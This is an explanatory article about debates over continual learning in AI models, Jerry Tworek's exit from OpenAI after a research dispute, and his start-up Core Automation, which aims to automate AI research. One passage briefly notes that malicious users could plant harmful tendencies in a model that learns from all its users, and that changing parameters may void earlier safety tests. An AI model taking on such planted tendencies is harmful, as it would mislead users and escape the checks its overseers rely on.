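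Google has published designs that move partway in this direction. Its Titans architecture attaches a small memory module to a frozen main model, and the module updates its own parameters when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses layers that change at different speeds, so that fast ones absorb new information while slow ones preserve the old. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard transformers on several tests. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not show whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such models probably just forget "a little bit less". Liu said human-level learning would also require a system to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

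Tworek thinks reinforcement learning is only one way of learning from experience, so it may not be enough as the built-in procedure. Someone learning football kicks the ball, sees where it goes and adjusts the next kick, which is close to reinforcement learning. Someone learning mathematics may read a definition, compare it with others and think about it until they see how the ideas connect, perhaps with no external reward and certainly without thousands of repetitions. Reinforcement learning for language models also compares many parallel attempts at the same problem, whereas a person has only one life to learn from. He suspects that the brain combines several learning methods.

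The mathematics example fits Tworek's argument a little awkwardly, because mathematics is where reinforcement learning has helped language models most. People learn it without rewards, but models can evidently learn it with them. The example works better as a point about efficiency. Reading a definition once can change what a person can do, while a model in training may get one number as feedback at the end of a long attempt.

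Anil has a separate complaint about transformers, which concerns depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. A transformer has somewhere between a few dozen layers and about a hundred, and information passes through them in order. If the model has L layers and writes T tokens before it finishes its answer, the longest possible sequence of steps is roughly

L × T

A 100-layer model performs 100 steps of computation if it answers in a single token, and about 100,000 if it first writes a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. On this view, o1's chain of thought makes up for a network with too few layers, but does so inefficiently because the model has to produce its tokens one at a time.

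People can read a chain of thought, which is an advantage of the patch that Anil's complaint leaves out. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki regards this as one of the more promising ways to find out what a model is doing. An architecture that did more of its work internally would presumably leave less to read.

Continual learning would bring a similar difficulty. A laboratory can test a model with fixed parameters before release and know that users will get the same model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if the parameters change every day. Patel adds that malicious users might be able to plant harmful tendencies in a model that learns from all its users.

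Tworek and Anil say the next architecture need not abandon the transformer completely, and Tworek thinks present methods can still make models much better at anything a laboratory chooses to train them to do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more radical. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he calls large language models a dead end and says that the right architecture would have no special training phase. He also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutskever's views are closer to Tworek's. He too sees a gap between models' test scores and their economic impact, and he agrees that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle.

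### The case for carrying on

Pachocki, who had given Tworek the GPUs to scale up the work behind o1, disagrees with him about how much is missing from current methods. When an interviewer asked him in April 2026 about people who had left OpenAI to work on continual learning, he said he was "a little confused" by the movement. He agreed that continual learning was the goal, but said that people had been excited about GPT-3 precisely because it could learn in context, and that the purpose of reinforcement learning was to make models better at this. He expected further ideas to help, and many of the improvements to come simply from scale.

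Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed case to Patel in February 2026. He said that a context of a million tokens holds as much as a person might read in days or weeks, and that this, together with the broad knowledge from training, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Patel asked about the 10 or 100 million tokens that six months on a job might take. Amodei answered that longer contexts were an engineering problem. The model has to train on long contexts, and the operator has to store intermediate results for every token in the chips' memory. In a standard transformer, that memory grows in proportion to the context, so a context a hundred times longer needs a hundred times as much of it.

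Amodei and Patel disagreed mainly about which jobs resemble programming. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints about Anthropic's coding agent, because the agent can read the code into its context. Patel replied that code is unusual because it provides a written record of what a newcomer needs to know. He had tried for years to use models for simple text tasks, such as choosing clips from a transcript, and got work he rated seven out of ten. He could teach a human editor to do better over time, but not the model.

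I'd expect both to be right about their own examples, which would make continual learning more important for some jobs than for others. 

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further than Amodei and calls continual learning a distraction for clever researchers, since "all we need to do is keep scaling systems". Amodei said that Anthropic was working on it and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He guessed that the country of geniuses would arrive in one to three years, or by early 2029 at the latest. Tworek's range is almost the same, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about how to get there.

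### Progress in 2026

Models with fixed parameters improved quickly in the months after Tworek's January interviews. In the First Proof challenge, mathematicians released problems from their own research whose solutions they had not published, and allowed about a week to solve them. OpenAI tried a model still in training on the problems. Pachocki saw it solve one from the field of his own doctorate, and said that within about an hour it produced ideas he would have been proud to have in a week or two. One of its proofs was much shorter than the intended one.

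In the same month as Tworek's interviews, a forecaster writing for Planned Obsolescence (2026) made predictions for the year. One was about the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that AI completes half the time. By early March, it already looked too cautious. The forecaster had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of specialized theorems, the forecaster thought this prediction had failed too, but the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

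These results count against Tworek's remark about hopelessness, at least as it applies to work on a single problem. A model that solves an unpublished research problem has probably got past some dead ends, and even early versions of o1 could detect a mistake and try something else. The results also weaken the claim that models succeed only at what they have practised, although laboratories train models heavily in mathematics, where an expert can check the answer.

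Mathematical proofs are much weaker evidence of lasting learning. Proving a theorem doesn't require months of experience in a particular workplace, and the model that proves one today will start the next problem with the same parameters. A better test would follow a model through months of the same job and compare it with a new employee, with both allowed to keep notes. If a model with a long context and good notes kept pace, Amodei and Pachocki would have the stronger argument.

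## The departure from OpenAI and the founding of Core Automation

Tworek announced his resignation on 5 January 2026. According to Wang, in *OpenAI loses key research leader Jerry Tworek after seven-year tenure*, he was then a vice president of research and told his colleagues in a memo before posting on X. He said he was leaving "to try and explore types of research that are hard to do at ...". Inshorts' *OpenAI's RL VP quits to do research* quotes him calling OpenAI "a special company", and Business Today reports that he credited it with making history and expected its impact to grow.

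The memo's phrase could refer to a shortage of money, bad management or a disagreement about science. The Decoder took it as criticism of chief executive Sam Altman's focus on products and revenue, but that was the outlet's guess. Tworek explained himself at more length a few days later on the Core Memory podcast.

### The reasons Tworek gave

OpenAI had about thirty employees when Tworek joined. By the time he left it had thousands, and he had found it hard to keep doing risky, pioneering work there, according to Core Memory. He thinks the large AI companies have become conservative, mostly because of their incentives. A company that must keep showing strong models to hold on to its users and justify its spending on chips has little room for projects that may produce nothing.

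Tworek thinks high pay has a similar effect. According to The Decoder, he called it "pretty crazy these days" and argued that researchers who are afraid of losing such jobs pursue quick, safe results. High pay could also have the opposite effect, because people with savings can more easily risk failure. OpenAI had reportedly just dropped a holding period on new employees' shares, which The Decoder suggests might make those employees bolder.

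Organization charts are another obstacle, and Tworek says they end up determining which research is possible. Each team has its own area, so it is unclear which team should take on an idea that needs people from several.

As a result, in his view, all the major laboratories are optimizing the same transformer technology, and most users can't tell the best models apart. Stellar Moments reports that he described this as too much exploitation and too little exploration, terms from his own field. A reinforcement learning system has to divide its attempts between actions already known to be good (exploitation) and unfamiliar ones that might be better (exploration). If it only exploits, it may never find the best action.

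A made-up example shows why sensible laboratories might still explore too little as a group. Suppose an idea for a new architecture has a 5% chance of working. A laboratory that backs it will probably lose its money, so each one has good reason to decline. But if ten laboratories each backed a different idea of this kind, and the ideas succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be

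1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Everyone could learn from that success, but the laboratories that failed would still have paid for their failures.

The complaint is somewhat overstated. Google published its Titans and Nested Learning designs while it was competing hard with OpenAI. According to Stellar Moments, Tworek also named exceptions outside the big companies: Ilya Sutskever, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and the games programmer John Carmack, who is trying to build intelligence by training on video games.

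Tworek said that Google had caught up because OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly to keep its lead, though he also credited Google with many good decisions. He was vague about what had gone wrong at OpenAI, but suggested that departures are sometimes a symptom of deeper problems. Asked about advertising in ChatGPT, he said only, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models."

He had more praise for Anthropic, which had impressed him over the past year by doing so well in coding with less computing power and a smaller team. This praise is in some tension with his criticism of the industry. Anthropic also builds on transformers, and he admired it for its focus and execution, which are strengths of exploitation.

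### The dispute with Pachocki

Sources told Maxwell Zeff of WIRED that Tworek left because OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute over research direction, according to Techmeme's summary in *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*.

In February, the Financial Times reported more details of the departure in a story that The Irish Times also published, under the title *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to Tworek said that he had asked for more computing power and staff, that the leadership refused, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, but people familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with his specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture was more promising.

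The account is plausible, although all these sources are anonymous and some of them may have spoken to both publications. Pachocki defended existing methods under his own name in April. The memo is also consistent with the account, since research is hard to do at a company that won't fund it.

The sourced reports make the general explanation less convincing, though. On the podcast Tworek described pressures that affect every large laboratory, but the reports describe a decision about one line of research, made by Pachocki, the chief scientist who had earlier found the GPUs for Tworek's gamble on o1. Pachocki was evidently willing to back a risky idea, so he may have thought that this one was worse.

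The Financial Times attributed the departure to a broader shift at OpenAI. Ten current and former employees told the newspaper that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the image and video generators DALL-E and Sora felt neglected. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT.

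This pressure probably made it harder to get chips for anything unusual, but a laboratory with no products could have had the same argument about architectures. The other two departures in the story don't fit its headline well either. Two people familiar with Andrea Vallone's exit said she had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had suggested that OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

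### How OpenAI says it divides its computing power

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's description in a reply that did not mention Tworek. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of bottom-up projects.

Chen had explained the system a month before the resignation, in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and Pachocki rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. They allocate computing power partly to show the roughly 500 research staff what the priorities are. Chen said the hardest decisions were telling people that OpenAI couldn't fund their project for now. He also said that exploration gets more computing power than training the models OpenAI releases, which he expected to surprise most people.

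Chen's claim and the employees' complaints could both be true. Experiments to improve the transformer and experiments to replace it would both count as exploration, so OpenAI could use most of its computing power for exploration and still give very little to people who want a different architecture. Chen did not say how the computing power was divided between the two. He did say that he and Pachocki had spent the previous six months strengthening pretraining, which suggests where some of the effort was going while Tworek was asking for more.

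Chen's best example of OpenAI's willingness to take risks was its work on reasoning, which he recalled as a very unpopular bet at the time because pretraining was going so well. This is fair evidence that OpenAI's system can support an unfashionable idea. The reasoning work was also Tworek's own project, so he had seen the system at its best before OpenAI turned him down.

### A laboratory that automates its own research

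Tworek co-founded Core Automation in 2026 and is its chief executive. Tech Jack Solutions' *Ex-OpenAI VP Launches Core Automation*, citing Business Insider, also names Joanne Jang, a former general manager at OpenAI, among the founding staff. By August the company had hired people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Axios (2026).

The company says it aims to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", beginning with its own research. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes a plan for small teams whose AI agents do work that used to take whole organizations. The teams would look for learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for architectures that scale better than transformers.

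Tworek described the method in August 2026 on the interview programme MTS. 许 gives a partial transcript in Chinese. Tworek divides AI laboratories into three generations. DeepMind and the early OpenAI started before anyone knew that large-scale AI would work. Anthropic and others came after GPT-3, when it was clear that more computation produced better models. The newest laboratories can use AI for AI research from their first day, so they can organize themselves around it.

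Tworek thinks of a laboratory as a process that turns computation into insight, and wants to run as many experiments as possible in a given time. For now, people at Core Automation supply the insights and choose the directions. Agents handle as much of the execution as they can, so that the researchers quickly get data on whether an idea works. He says that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would be a 30-fold acceleration.

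The arithmetic is right, but it requires every part of the experiment to get 30 times faster. If agents speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing and fixing code takes half of the month, and waiting for the chips and thinking about the results takes the other half, agents that code 30 times faster would speed up the work by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30), or about 1.9. Even instant coding would only double the pace. The gain would be much closer to Tworek's figure for a small test of a new architecture, which may be nearly all coding, but not for a large training run, because computation takes most of the time.

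Easier coding is also why Tworek thinks a new laboratory has a chance against the transformer. In the past, researchers with an idea for a different architecture first had to write difficult code. If the idea worked on a small scale, they then had to win approval for a team and a great deal of computing power to scale it up. Researchers abandoned many ideas along the way. Coding agents make the first stage much easier, so Core Automation can try designs that others gave up on. Tworek calls the alternative, hiring some researchers and training transformers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, a losing game.

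The larger companies also have coding agents, and far more chips, so Core Automation's advantage would have to come mainly from its willingness to try ideas they turn down. Agents also help less in the second stage, when showing that an idea works requires expensive computation.

In January, if Stellar Moments' summary is accurate, Tworek recommended running fewer experiments and thinking harder about them, but in August he wanted as many experiments as possible. The two positions are compatible if agents give people more time to think, though a laboratory that gets results every day could just as easily end up with more than anyone can understand. AGI House draws a similar lesson from a conversation with him: "There is no way to outsource your understanding."

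The company also intends to sell what it learns. Tworek wants to use his own firm as the blueprint for a "company brain", a system that holds all of a company's information and that employees use through a terminal. He expects the most bureaucratic large companies to automate first. He imagines that people will eventually live rather like ancient Greek philosophers, exercising and arguing in the square.

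### Two more years for human researchers

The MTS interviewer asked how much longer people would have to stay involved in research. Tworek roughly estimated that they would play an important part in AI discoveries for at least two more years. In the headline, 许 treats this minimum as a deadline, with two years left. The article also attributes to Tworek the stronger forecast that in two years the whole cycle from idea to data will be automatic and people will matter as little as they do in chess.

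He thinks people still have some time because agents' ideas are poor. Agents can be creative, he says, but their varied ideas usually aren't good, and no model understands the subject as deeply as someone who has spent ten years on it. Agents are very good, though, at carrying out reasonably clear instructions.

Even so, agents that do well on single tasks may struggle with a whole experiment. If an experiment has five tasks in a row and agents complete each one unaided 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Someone would have to step in the rest of the time, which would make it harder to shorten the work from a month to a day.

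Tworek's estimate depends mostly on how soon agents learn to choose good directions, and he gave no measurements of that ability. OpenAI has a similar goal. Chen said in the Irish Times story that the company's long-term research roadmap leads towards an automated researcher, but he gave no date.

### Money and output

Reports about Core Automation's funding often confuse the amount it sought with the amount it raised. AI CERTs' *AI Startup Funding*, citing documents seen by The Information, reports that the company began seeking $500 million to $1 billion within weeks of its incorporation. According to the market-research firm Sacra, it had raised $100 million by May 2026, reportedly from investors including Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel.

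| Stage | Amount | Company valuation | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks after incorporation | $500 million to $1 billion | Not given | Sought | AI CERTs |
| First round, closed by May 2026 | $100 million | $1 billion | Raised | Sacra |
| Early talks, May 2026 | $300–500 million | About $4 billion | Sought | Sacra |
| Filing with the US securities regulator, August 2026 | Up to $500 million | Not given | Sought | Axios |

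Sacra calls $4 billion the company's most recent reported valuation, but that was a target for a round still under discussion. The August filing may well concern the same round, in which case it would be wrong to add the two amounts.

As of early December 2026, Core Automation does not appear to have published a model, a research paper or a safety policy. When the MTS interviewer asked in August how things were going, Tworek talked about the kind of laboratory he was trying to build and did not mention any results. The company is young and has had little time to produce a new architecture, but a safety policy would take less time. Such a policy matters because Core Automation wants agents to run its experiments and its models to keep learning from their users.
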